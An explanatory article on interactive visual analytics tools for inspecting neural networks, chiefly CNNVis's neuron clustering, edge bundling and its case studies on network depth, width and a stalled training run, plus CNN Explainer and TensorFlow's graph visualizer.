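# Visual analytics systems for explaining deep neural networks

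## What is a visual analytics system for a neural network?

A visual analytics system for a neural network is an interactive program for examining what happens inside the network. It records numbers from the network as it runs, condenses them, and draws the results as linked graphs, grids and plots that the user can search, filter and compare. Researchers have built many such systems since about 2017, mostly for developers who want to find out why a network works or fails. This is hard to find out because a trained network consists of numbers, often many millions of them, and none has a meaning that anyone could look up.

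The term "visual analytics" comes from a wider field. *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) repeats the field's standard definition of visual analytics as a combination of automated analysis and interactive pictures that lets people reason about data too large and complex to read directly. The neighbouring field of information visualization also makes interactive pictures, but *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the two by emphasis, with visual analytics centred on the reasoning that the pictures support.

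### A small image classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. One example is Tiny VGG, which Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) trained in *CNN EXPLAINER* to sort small colour photographs into ten everyday classes, including pizza, bell pepper, ladybug and espresso.

A photograph enters the model as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The units that process these numbers are neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function f to the sum:

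activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. The output of f is the neuron's activation for that photograph. A common choice for f is max(0, z), which turns every negative sum z into zero. Without a nonlinear f, any stack of neurons would reduce to a single weighted sum.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous one as its inputs. Tiny VGG is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type suited to images. Each neuron in its convolutional layers slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, producing a map of activations. Early layers of a CNN respond to edges, and later layers respond to things as complex as a car's headlights. After four convolutional layers, Tiny VGG has reduced the photograph to ten 13-by-13 maps,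 or 1,690 numbers. Each of the ten output neurons, one per class, computes a score from a weighted sum of all 1,690 numbers. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of all ten results.

The weights start at random values. During training, an algorithm uses many labelled photographs to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The finished model correctly classified 70.8 per cent of a separate set of photographs.

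One student gave the model a photograph of a bell pepper pizza. It returned "bell pepper" with a probability of 0.71 and "ladybug" with 0.2, so the underlying scores were only about 1.3 apart. The student guessed that a red dot in the photograph might explain the ladybug. He could inspect every number behind the result, but he could not tell from the arithmetic alone whether he was right.

### From numbers to linked pictures

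An activation matrix shows many activations at once. Each row is an input or a class, each column is a neuron, and colour shows the size of the activation. The row for a class is the average over its inputs. If a network confuses pizzas with ladybugs, a neuron that is strongly active in both rows may be contributing to the error. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues report in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) that ActiVis, a system Facebook deployed for its own engineers, shows single inputs and user-defined groups in the same matrix. An engineer can therefore compare one misclassified input with the average of its class.

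Activations can also serve as coordinates. The 1,690 numbers for a photograph place it at a point in a 1,690-dimensional space, and a projection flattens that space into a map on which similar photographs should lie close together. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most, while t-SNE tries to preserve neighbourhoods. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, maps both inputs and neurons, with one point for each input or neuron. A series of input maps, one per layer, can show the classes separating as the data pass through the network. No flat map keeps all the distances of the original space, however, so a cluster on the map suggests a group but needs checking.

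Most systems place several such displays side by side as coordinated views, in which a selection in one display updates the others. Suppose three photos of pizza appear among the ladybugs on the map. The user draws a loop around them, the matrix narrows to their three rows, and another panel shows the photos. Users of nearly every system routinely move between displays in this way.

### What interaction adds to a picture

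Much research on explaining neural networks produces still images. A saliency map overlays a heatmap on a photograph to mark the pixels that contributed most to the result. Feature visualization alters an artificial image step by step to maximize a chosen neuron's activation, which gives an impression of what that neuron responds to. Papers on these methods often print hundreds of such images on a page. Hohman and colleagues found that interaction was uncommon in this work because the papers' contribution was the algorithms.

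A saliency map of the pizza might well highlight the red dot, but the user would still not know which neurons were involved or whether red dots have the same effect in other photographs. La Rosa and colleagues criticize heatmaps in general for showing people which pixels mattered but leaving them to infer why.

Designers of visual analytics systems commonly follow Ben Shneiderman's 1996 rule, "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The overview shows what is typical, so that unusual cases stand out. Users can then select an unusual case, drill down to the neurons behind it, and compare it with ordinary cases to see whether those neurons behave differently. Daniel Keim and colleagues later amended the rule to put computation before the overview, because with this much data the program must pick out what is important before it can show even a first picture.

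Systems differ in how much they let the user change. Of the 67 that La Rosa and colleagues reviewed, 37 only let the user browse recorded data. Another 20 accept changes to the input, such as erasing part of a photograph, and the remaining 10 let the user alter the model itself, for instance by switching off neurons. In the ladybug example, browsing could only make the student's guess more or less plausible, whereas painting over the red dot and running the model again would test it.

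### Wiring diagrams and portraits of neurons

The most obvious way to draw a network is as a wiring diagram. In *Opening the Black Box*, Tzeng and Ma (2005) drew each neuron as a node and each weight as a line. Diagrams of weights already existed, but Tzeng and Ma added the input data. When a user selected a set of e-mails or a point in a brain scan, the colours and line widths changed to show how the network handled that selection.

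Line width posed a problem. A large weight leading into a middle-layer neuron means little if the weight leading out of it is close to zero. For a single selected input, Tzeng and Ma therefore multiplied the two weights and drew the product. For a set of inputs they adapted an older formula, which takes the same products and divides each by the sum over all inputs to that neuron:

share of input i at neuron j = |wᵢⱼ · wⱼₒ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ · wⱼₒ|

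Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to neuron j, and wⱼₒ is the weight from neuron j to the output. An input's importance is the sum of its shares over all the neurons. In the formula as printed, though, wⱼₒ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the intended correction is lost. A middle neuron with almost no influence on the output would count as much as any other.

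The diagrams were still useful in practice. In a network for finding boundaries in a head scan, Tzeng and Ma removed four middle neurons that looked unimportant, which cut the computation needed for classification by 15 per cent and changed the result by about 0.5 per cent. They then tried a spam filter with 82 inputs and 100 middle neurons, but conceded that a diagram of this size, with 8,200 lines before the output layer, becomes cluttered and hard to study. Tiny VGG, which was small by the standards of its day, needs 16,900 lines for its last step alone. To deal with the clutter, Tzeng and Ma used a separate panel of the input words, ordered by how often each occurs in spam. The panel is easy to read but leaves out the network.

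Computer vision researchers instead made images of what single neurons respond to. Hohman and colleagues credit Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus with popularizing this approach, through a method that traces activations back to the pixels that caused them. The approach worked for large networks because each image covered only one neuron. One neuron's image might resemble a wheel and another's a car window, but the images don't show whether a later neuron combines them. Feature visualization researchers have themselves questioned whether a neuron has one consistent meaning across different inputs. CNNVis, which appeared in 2016, put such images inside the nodes of a simplified diagram of the network's connections.

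### Tools for developers and tools for learners

In their survey, Hohman and colleagues sort the field by six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. For example, Tzeng and Ma helped network designers and users (who) interpret the networks and make them smaller (why). They drew weights together with data (what) as a node diagram (how), mostly after training (when), for brain scans and e-mail (where). The survey lists interpretation, debugging, choosing between models, and teaching under "why". It lists model developers, people who apply ready-made models, and non-experts under "who".

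Other systems are built for teaching. CNN Explainer, the program in which Tiny VGG runs, opens with an overview of all the activation maps. Clicking a neuron fades out the distant layers and animates the kernel sliding over its input, and a further click shows the formula with the actual numbers. Wang and colleagues chose this sequence after interviewing four instructors and surveying 19 former students, who had trouble connecting the arithmetic of a layer with the structure of the whole network. The 16 students who then tried the program rated it above 6 out of 7 on average for everything except ease of understanding. Some of them could follow what a layer computes but still wanted to know why that computation is useful. The program does not cover training, which *NeuroViz* (2026) shows in an interactive view of the forward and backward passes.

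*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies the design to the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. The program runs GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in a web browser. A user types a text, follows it through the model to the probabilities for the next word, and can change those probabilities by moving a slider. More than 490,000 people have used it. The evidence that it teaches is better than usual. In a study, 90 novices used the program, read a blog post or watched a video, then took a closed-book quiz of seven questions. The program's users got 73.3 per cent right, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group rated its own understanding about as high as the program's users did but scored no better than the blog readers, which suggests that such tools shouldn't be judged by how satisfied their users feel. However,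 the quiz came straight after the lesson, and the three instructors who set the learning objectives and helped to review the questions included two of the program's authors.

The term "novice" is used loosely. *AnimatedLLM* (2026) classes Transformer Explainer as a tool for researchers or more knowledgeable audiences, and *PatchLens* (2026) tries to bring techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to non-experts.

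A quiz can test whether someone understands how a convolution works because the examiner already knows the answer. When a developer asks why a model identifies a ladybug in a picture of a pizza, nobody knows the answer beforehand, so an evaluator can't judge whether a tool helped by checking the developer's explanation against a known answer.

### The size and direction of the field

The field is small and young. La Rosa and colleagues collected 196 papers and kept 67, leaving out teaching tools, static pictures and programs that only track performance. Only two of the 67 were published in 2015 and 2016 combined, and the yearly number peaked at 19 in 2020. About 85 per cent of the systems are for people who design or train networks, and ten are for end users such as doctors. CNNs were the most common subject until 2018. In 2021, 42 per cent of the papers covered transformers.

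In *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined 128 papers on machine learning models of every kind, published from 2010 to 2024 at the main visualization conference and its former visual analytics branch. They found a surge in papers that began in 2017 and has not ended. In 93.8 per cent of the papers, at least one figure shows the model's outputs, and the most common purpose is to evaluate performance. Papers about a model's structure or internal states are fewer and have become rarer in recent years, but they receive disproportionately many citations.

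Language models did much of the sorting for this survey, using at most three figures from each paper, so the percentages are approximate. The recent decline may also be partly due to work being published elsewhere. Wu and colleagues covered only one conference series, so their count would miss the interactive tools that AI companies now publish for tracing a model's internals, such as Anthropic's Circuit Tracer.

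## How does CNNVis turn an image classifier into a readable graph?

CNNVis draws a convolutional network as a much smaller graph by grouping neurons that behave alike into one box and drawing many connections as one strand. In *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) describe designing it with six deep learning researchers over twelve months, with discussions every two weeks. Three of the six were also co-authors, so some of the people who judged the tool had also made it.

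The six already had software that reported a network's overall error and the gradient of each weight (the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes). But they couldn't use it to see what a given neuron did for a given class of image, and when a training run failed they mostly relied on trial and error. They asked for an overview of what the neurons had learned, a way to correct the program's grouping of neurons, and more than one way of looking at each neuron. They also wanted to see how simple features such as stripes combine into complex ones such as a cat, and to have an overview of the gradients, which can number in the millions.

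Data pass through a CNN in one direction, so its neurons and connections form a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of nodes joined by one-way edges that never form a loop. Tzeng and Ma had drawn a graph of this kind, and it was already cluttered at 8,200 lines. CNNVis condenses the graph before drawing it.

### Grouping layers and neurons

Most of the examples use BaseCNN, a network supplied by one of the six researchers. It has ten convolutional layers in four groups of two, two, three and three. Each group ends in a max-pooling layer, which shrinks the activation maps by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. BaseCNN sorts images into ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels,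 with 50,000 used for training and the other 10,000 for testing.

CNNVis first groups the layers, starting a new group after each pooling layer, and shows one representative layer per group. The overview of BaseCNN therefore has four convolutional columns instead of ten, and the user can expand any group to see the rest. Liu and colleagues also considered merging neighbouring layers whose activations vary to a similar degree, but they used the pooling layers instead. The program also merges each convolutional layer with the rectified linear unit (ReLU) that follows it, the function max(0, z), because the researchers were interested in the ReLU's output.

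Next, CNNVis groups the neurons within a layer, on the assumption that neurons with similar activations have similar roles. Comparing two neurons on every training image would take too long, so the program averages over each class:

aₙ(c) = (1/N) · Σ aₙ(s), summed over the N training images s of class c

Here aₙ(s) is the activation of neuron n for image s. With m classes, each neuron has m averages, [aₙ(c₁), aₙ(c₂), …, aₙ(cₘ)]. For BaseCNN, that is ten numbers per neuron instead of 50,000. Suppose three neurons have these averages for automobiles, trucks and cats: (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), (0.8, 0.9, 0.0) and (0.1, 0.0, 0.7). CNNVis will probably put the first two in the same cluster and the third in a different one.

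The averages save time but hide differences within a class. If half the cars are red, a neuron that responds with 1.0 to every red car and 0 to all others has the same average, 0.5, as a neuron that responds with 0.5 to every car. The student's suspicion about the red dot on the pizza concerns this kind of difference. Liu and colleagues also do not explain how they reduce the map of activations that a convolutional neuron produces for each image to the single number the formula takes.

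The user can cluster the neurons with either K-Means or MeanShift, two standard methods. K-Means needs the number of clusters in advance. It places that many centres, assigns each neuron to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. MeanShift moves each point step by step towards the densest region nearby, so the data determine the number of clusters, which helps when the user doesn't know how many to expect. Both methods can misplace neurons, so their results need correcting. One of the researchers found a neuron that responded to a patch of colour in a cluster of neurons for black-and-white patterns, and dragged it to a cluster where it fitted better.

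### Two pictures of a cluster

Each cluster appears as a large rectangle, which the user can fill with either of two pictures, one of which shows image patches. To find these, CNNVis runs a large set of patches from the training photographs through the network and keeps the five that activate each neuron most strongly. It displays the strongest of the five, and the user can flip through the other four. Liu and colleagues chose these real patches, which differ from the artificial images of feature visualization, because they are quick to compute and easy to understand.

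A larger patch marks a more important neuron. The user chooses whether to measure importance by average activation on some set of classes, maximum activation, or the neuron's contribution to the final result. Patches of different sizes don't fit into a regular grid, so CNNVis has to pack them into as small a rectangle as possible. The best available packing algorithm took less than 0.1 seconds for 15 rectangles but more than an hour for 25, and a cluster can contain hundreds of neurons. CNNVis therefore splits a cluster into small subgroups, reserves an area for each, and packs them separately.

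The other picture is an activation matrix, here with neurons as rows and classes as columns. An earlier prototype showed activation only by size, and the researchers rejected it because they could not compare a neuron's behaviour across classes. They preferred the matrix but could see no pattern in it because the rows were in no particular order. CNNVis now places similar rows next to each other by maximizing the sum of the cosine similarities between adjacent rows. Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size, so (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) count as identical. The columns keep the same order in every cluster so that users can compare clusters.

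Liu's doctoral thesis, *Visual Analytics of Machine Learning Models* (2018), treats the ordering of rows as a travelling-salesman problem, in which each neuron is a city and dissimilar neurons are far apart. Solving it exactly takes a number of steps proportional to 2ᴺ · N² for N neurons, which is about 400 million for 20 neurons and nearly a trillion for 30. The program therefore divides a large cluster into subclusters, much as it does for packing, then solves the smaller problems and joins the results.

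The user switches between the patches and the matrix instead of seeing them overlaid, because the researchers found that each was already visually crowded enough. Selecting a few classes fades out every neuron that doesn't respond strongly to them.

### Bundling the edges

Clustering reduces the number of nodes and lines, but too many lines remain. Liu and colleagues first drew every connection as a curve, and the researchers complained of clutter. They then tried an existing method that merges lines running close together on the screen. This made the picture tidier, but each bundle mixed strong and weak connections, and the researchers were mainly interested in the strong ones. The researchers had asked for bundles, but only realized what should go into each one after seeing this version.

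The final method starts by measuring how strongly each cluster in one layer connects to each cluster in the next. For each pair of clusters, CNNVis averages the positive weights and the negative weights separately so that they do not cancel out. If a pair is connected by two weights, +0.8 and −0.8, a single average would be zero, as if the clusters were unconnected, even though one weight strongly raises the activation of its target and the other strongly lowers it. Separate averages can still hide a single strong connection between two large clusters. For example, one weight of 0.9 among 99 weights of 0.01 gives an average of about 0.02.

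The program then finds the strongest connection between the two layers, whether positive or negative, and selects all edges of the same sign whose strength differs from it by less than a user-set tolerance τ. If the strongest edge is +0.8 and τ is 0.15, edges of 0.75 and 0.7 are also selected, while an edge of 0.6 is left for later. A larger τ gives fewer bundles, with more variation in edge strength within each.

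CNNVis searches the selected edges for biclusters, each a set of inputs and a set of outputs in which every input connects to every output. Sun, Zhao and colleagues, in *The Effect of Edge Bundling and Seriation on Sensemaking of Biclusters*, give the example of four students who all take the same three courses. CNNVis finds biclusters with Apriori, an algorithm known for finding products that customers often buy together. Each input cluster is treated as a shopping basket, and the output clusters it connects to through selected edges are the products in it. Suppose that inputs A and B each connect to outputs 1, 2 and 3, and input C connects only to 2 and 3. Outputs 2 and 3 then occur together in three baskets, which makes a bicluster of three inputs and two outputs. Outputs 1, 2 and 3 occur together in two baskets, which makes another. The algorithm keeps only closed sets, to which no output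 can be added without losing an input.

After extracting these biclusters, CNNVis removes their edges from the pool and repeats the procedure with the strongest edge left, until that edge falls below a threshold the user also sets. Weaker edges stay hidden unless the user asks for them. *A Visual Analysis System for Analyzing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a short workshop paper on CNNVis, describes a control panel for filtering edges and changing what their colours stand for.

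Finally, the program draws each bicluster as a small rectangle between the two layers. If four input clusters all connect to five output clusters, drawing each connection separately would take 4 × 5 = 20 lines. Linking each cluster to the rectangle instead takes only 4 + 5 = 9. The reduction grows with the size of the bicluster. Ten inputs and ten outputs need 20 links instead of 100, while two inputs and two outputs need four either way. Green links show positive weights and red links show negative ones, and the rectangle is divided into green and red according to how many edges of each kind it contains.

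These edges show the network's learned weights rather than its response to a particular image. Tzeng and Ma varied the width of their lines with the input data, whereas a thick edge in CNNVis may start from neurons that the image does not activate. The user has to consult the activation matrix to see whether those neurons are active.

Sun and colleagues directly tested whether bundles help people read a graph, though without neural networks. They studied BiSet, a design that several of them had created and that CNNVis had adapted. Twenty graduate students looked for groups of people with, for example, similar careers in two linked lists with 58 entries and 83 connections. With bundles, a larger share of their answers was justified, and they inspected fewer entries per justified answer, but they were no faster. The bundled version also highlighted related entries differently, so the bundles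 may not account for all of the improvement.

Nine participants explained their answers by pointing to the "strongest" connections when edges were unbundled, but none did when they were bundled. This matters for CNNVis because a neural network's connections vary in strength, whereas BiSet's either exist or don't. Sun and colleagues think a matrix may be the better choice for connections that vary in strength. CNNVis partly avoids the problem by bundling only edges of similar strength, but nobody has tested whether that is enough.

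### Depth and width

Liu and colleagues first tested CNNVis using handwritten digits and a network with two convolutional layers. This was useful for checking the program but taught them almost nothing about diagnosing or improving a network, so they moved to CIFAR-10 and BaseCNN. One team member, E2, began with the overview. He saw that neurons in the lower layers responded to corners, stripes and patches of colour, and those in the higher layers to things like whole automobiles. Researchers already knew this about CNNs, so the result mainly served as a check on the tool.

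E2 then compared automobiles with trucks. In the lower layers, the two classes shared features such as wheels, which can't be used to tell them apart. Higher up, he looked at how "pure" the clusters were. A cluster is pure if the patches that most strongly activate its neurons all come from one class. He wanted impure clusters in the lower layers, where neurons should detect many kinds of features, and pure ones near the output, where the network has to separate the classes. In the last convolutional layer of BaseCNN, all the clusters looked pure.

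To study depth, E2 compared BaseCNN with a version that lacked the fourth group of convolutional layers and a version with twice as many convolutional layers.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| ShallowCNN | 7 | 11.94% |
| BaseCNN | 10 | 11.33% |
| DeepCNN | 20 | 14.77% |

ShallowCNN had many more impure clusters at the top than BaseCNN, and E2 concluded that a network without enough depth often fails to separate similar classes. But the difference in error is 61 photographs out of 10,000, and Liu and colleagues report only one figure per network. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) reports a spread of about one percentage point in the accuracy of a comparable network trained several times on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The difference could therefore be due to chance, and ShallowCNN may not really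 be worse than BaseCNN.

In DeepCNN, E2 noticed that almost all the edges into the first layer of the fourth group were green, meaning their weights were positive. The layer's inputs came from ReLUs, so none was negative. Positive weights on such inputs give positive sums, which a ReLU passes through unchanged, so the layer was close to a linear function. Several layers after it looked the same. Consecutive linear layers reduce to one, because multiplying by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂ is the same as multiplying once by W₂W₁. E2 concluded that these layers were redundant.

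This is probably the best observation in the case study, because the colour of the edges pointed to a mechanism that no one could have inferred from the error rate. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) later supported the general point by measuring how similarly layers represent the same images. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight times its original depth, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. But doubling that network's original depth improved its accuracy, whereas doubling BaseCNN's depth made its accuracy worse.

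Redundancy alone does not explain the higher error, because layers that add nothing should leave the error at 11.33 per cent. E2 thought that redundancy might also make learning less effective. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) offers a related explanation. It found that deeper plain networks have a higher error on CIFAR-10, even on their training images, which means that the training procedure fails to find weights that a deep network could in principle have. DeepCNN's training error would help to show whether this had happened, but Liu and colleagues don't report it.

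For width, the CNNVis paper does report the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to minimize. ×4 means that each layer has four times as many neurons as in BaseCNN.

| Network | Parameters | Training loss | Test loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseCNN×4 | 4.22 million | 0.04 | 0.51 | 12.33% |
| BaseCNN×2 | 2.11 million | 0.07 | 0.43 | 11.47% |
| BaseCNN | 1.05 million | 0.16 | 0.40 | 11.33% |
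| BaseCNN×0.5 | 0.53 million | 0.34 | 0.40 | 12.61% |
| BaseCNN×0.25 | 0.26 million | 0.65 | 0.53 | 17.39% |

The network that is four times as wide has a tiny loss on its training images and a much larger one on the test images. It has overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidental details of the training data. E2 knew this from the table and used CNNVis to find out which layers showed it. The upper layers looked much like BaseCNN's. In the lower layers, he immediately saw the same image patch in several places, and the matrix confirmed that many neurons had nearly identical activations. He inferred that the lower layers contained redundant neurons and were the ones to narrow.

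He doesn't seem to have tried it, at least in the published case. Tzeng and Ma had removed neurons that looked unimportant and measured the change in the result. The same test would have shown whether the duplicates in BaseCNN×4 were superfluous. The number of duplicates also depends on what counts as "nearly identical". *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counted redundant features in a CIFAR-10 network with ten convolutional layers, and the share ranged from 12.9 to 37.8 per cent depending on how similar two features had to be to count as redundant. Extra width doesn't always reduce accuracy either. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports accuracies of about 96 per cent for networks ten times the standard width, although these had a different architecture and trained on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the photographs.

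The narrowest network, by contrast, was too simple for the task, and its last convolutional layer contained several impure clusters. In one, three neurons had trucks as their top patches and a fourth had an automobile. The matrix showed that the fourth neuron responded about equally to both classes, so it could not help tell them apart.

E2 expected purity to be a useful criterion for other CNNs too, but *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives some reason for doubt. It added a training penalty that discouraged class selectivity in individual neurons. Average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.12 with no significant loss of accuracy, and accuracy suffered only when selectivity was reduced further. This doesn't refute E2, because purity is a property of clusters rather than single neurons, but it suggests that a network can classify well with less selective neurons. Researchers are still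 studying how well a CNN's activations separate the classes, and *ChannelExplorer* (Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2026) presents a new tool for exploring this.

### A training run that stalled

The second published case concerns a failure that had already defeated the researcher involved, E3. He had changed BaseCNN in two ways. He removed the softmax function, so that the network returned raw scores in place of probabilities, and he replaced the usual loss with hinge loss. For two classes, hinge loss is

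loss = max(0, 1 − t · o)

where o is the network's score and t is +1 or −1, depending on the correct class. The loss is zero once the score is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Training got stuck when the loss had fallen to about 2.0, far from a good accuracy. E3 had inserted code to print all kinds of debugging information, read through a great deal of it, and given up.

Liu and colleagues loaded a snapshot of the stuck network into CNNVis. E3 first coloured the edges by how much each weight was still changing relative to its size. The edges outside the top two layers were barely visible, and a line chart of the average relative changes confirmed that the weights there had almost stopped changing. He then coloured the edges by weight and found that an overwhelming majority of the weights were negative.

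The image patches were of little use because the network had not learned much, so he turned to the activation matrices. Some were blank because their neurons had zero activation for all ten classes. He expanded the second, third and fourth groups of layers and saw that the proportion of such neurons grew from the lower layers to the higher ones. He also found that the inputs to their ReLUs were always negative.

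This gave him the explanation. The inputs to a layer come from the previous layer's ReLUs and cannot be negative, so negative weights give a negative sum. For instance, inputs of 0.5 and 1.2 with weights of −0.3 and −0.4 give −0.63, which the ReLU turns into zero. When the sum is negative, a small change in the weights leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is also zero. The training algorithm adjusts weights in proportion to their gradients, so these weights do not change. If the sum is negative for every image, training cannot make the neuron active again.

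Machine learning researchers call this the dying ReLU problem. According to *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024), high learning rates, meaning large adjustments at each step of training, and strongly negative biases make it worse. E3's diagnosis explains why the network could not recover, but a single snapshot can't show how the weights became negative. Part of what he saw also occurs in networks that have finished training. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) found with CIFAR-10 that neurons in layers without shortcut connections are generally active less than half the time, and that activity tends to decline from input to output. Lower activity near the output is therefore not in itself a sign of failure. Neurons that are inactive for every class, together with weights that have stopped changing, are much stronger evidence.

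E3 repaired the network by adding batch normalization before each ReLU. This operation takes the sums z that a neuron computes for a batch of training images, and rescales them:

z′ = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sums over the batch, and γ and β are numbers the network learns. Training usually starts with γ = 1 and β = 0, so the rescaled sums average zero and cannot all be negative, whatever the signs of the weights. Some pass through the ReLU, so learning can continue. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) likewise concludes that batch normalization prevents neurons from dying.

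The repaired network reached an error of 9.43 per cent, compared with 11.33 per cent for BaseCNN. This difference of 1.9 points is not a reliable measure of what CNNVis contributed, because all of it could have come from adding batch normalization. The repaired network also has a different loss function and output, and Liu and colleagues report no BaseCNN with batch normalization for comparison. Batch normalization often improves networks that have nothing wrong with them. In *Deep Gradient Boosting* (2019), it reduced the error of a similar network on CIFAR-10 from 10.50 to 8.82 per cent, a gain of almost the same size. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) reports a gain of three points, or four when the training data included altered copies of the images, and *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* reports a gain of more than six.

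The diagnosis also helped E3 train a network he had given up on, though he may not have needed CNNVis to do it. Batch normalization had been around since 2015, and he might have tried it without knowing what was wrong. He could also have found the fault by printing a count of silent neurons in each layer, but only if he had thought to count them, and he had already printed a lot of numbers without finding it. He said he would use batch normalization with hinge loss in future, a lesson he could not have drawn from a lucky guess.

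### What CNNVis cannot show

CNNVis analyses one snapshot of a network at a time. All six researchers wanted it connected to the training process so that they could follow a run as it happened, but Liu and colleagues found it hard to decide which snapshots to select and how to compare them. Later tools analyse the training process. DGMTracker, which Liu presents in his thesis, records how activations, gradients and weights change over a whole training run of a generative model, a network that produces data such as images. It draws a sample of these changes as lines, keeping unusual ones, and traces how neurons influence one another to find where a failure began. *DeepEyes*, by Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, analyses a network while it is still training.

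The activation matrix works for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but becomes unwieldy above about a hundred, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has more than a thousand. Liu and colleagues suggest shrinking the matrix by merging similar classes into one column. But if automobiles and trucks had shared a column, E2 could not have found the neuron that failed to distinguish them.

Even specialists also need one or two hours to learn the display. CNNVis merges all the connections between two clusters into one edge, which led two of the researchers to mistake a whole cluster for a single neuron at first. They therefore took the patches of several neurons for the features of one. This is a serious mistake in a tool meant to show what each neuron does, and Liu and colleagues wanted a clearer design before offering CNNVis to students or to researchers in other fields.

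CNNVis only works on networks without loops, because its layout places each node by its position in a DAG. This excludes recurrent networks, which feed some of their output back in as input. Unrolling the loop into a chain of copies would turn such a network into a DAG, but a very deep one that takes more computation to analyse.

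## How do tools show a model made of hundreds of operations?

The boxes in CNNVis stand for groups of neurons. A developer who wants to know how a model is put together needs a computation graph instead. Its nodes are operations, such as multiplying two matrices or adding a bias, and the data that pass between them. *Towards Efficient Visual Simplification of Computational Graphs in Deep Neural Networks* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the function m = (x + y) · ln z. One operation adds x and y, another takes the logarithm of z, and the last multiplies the two results.

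A layer of neurons needs very few operations. If W holds the layer's weights, X its inputs and B its biases, then WX + B takes one multiplication and one addition, however many neurons the layer has. Making a network wider therefore adds no nodes to its graph, but making it deeper does, and so does bookkeeping. In TensorFlow, Google's software library for building neural networks, three lines of code that create a grid of weights, set it to zero and log its values produce five nodes: the zeros, the weights, and three operations that assign the zeros to the weights, read the weights and log them. ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, has 1,120 operations and 1,629 connections in the version that Pan and colleagues drew. BERT, a language model from 2018, has 5,698 operations and 7,340 connections.

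### Folding the graph

Google's model developers used to sketch their networks by hand to understand them and explain them to colleagues. *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) describes the TensorFlow Graph Visualizer, which draws a diagram of the network from the program itself. The diagram's nodes are operations and its edges are tensors, grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. Standard graph-drawing software, which arranges nodes in rows so that the edges run in one direction, gave a cluttered picture even for WX + B, so the visualizer simplifies the graph before drawing it.

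It first removes constants and logging operations. Each connects to only one other operation, so removing it leaves every path between the remaining nodes intact.

TensorFlow's visualizer groups operations by name. Developers can give operations names that look like file paths, such as "weights/Assign" and "weights/read", and the visualizer puts everything under "weights" into one box. Boxes can contain other boxes, and users click to open or close them. Names are optional, but many developers already used them for debugging, so the grouping required little extra work.

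All the edges between two boxes become a single edge. This is possible because an edge in a computation graph shows only that data pass from one operation to another. CNNVis could not merge edges as freely because its edges had weights and its users cared about the strong ones. Merging also lets the program lay out the contents of each box separately, so opening one does not rearrange the whole diagram.

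A few boxes still connect to almost everything. The operations that compute gradients, save the model's state and report errors all take data from every main layer. The visualizer moves such boxes to the right of the screen and replaces their edges with small icons on the layers they connect to. It chooses boxes at the end of the graph that have many incoming edges and boxes at the start that have many outgoing edges. Edge counts don't show whether a box matters to the user, but the user can put it back into the main graph or take out others.

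Finally, the program gives boxes with identical internal wiring the same colour. In one demonstration, a network for classifying photographs has two convolutional layers of the same colour. Opening one reveals a convolution, an addition and a ReLU, and the user can assume the other contains the same operations. The colour does not reflect the weights, however, so the two layers may have learned to detect different things.

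Wongsuphasawat and colleagues collected feedback from a questionnaire inside Google, mailing lists and online articles. One developer, whose model came out of several layers of functions and settings, wrote that "it's good to verify that we got what we intended". Another used the diagram to look up a tensor's name to track its values elsewhere. People also put screenshots into tutorials and questions on programming forums. This feedback is good evidence that developers wanted and used the tool, but it doesn't show how often the diagram led them to an error or whether they would have found the error as quickly in the code. Halldor Thorhallsson, in course slides that share the paper's title, judged the tool "infinitely better than sketches" but found it hard to see quickly how data flow through a network, and wanted a way to compare two versions of a graph.

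### When the names mislead

Many users repeatedly renamed their operations until the diagram matched their own idea of the model, especially before showing it to others. Renaming makes the diagram clearer, but the boxes then show how the developer thinks about the model. The program cannot check whether the operations in a box belong together.

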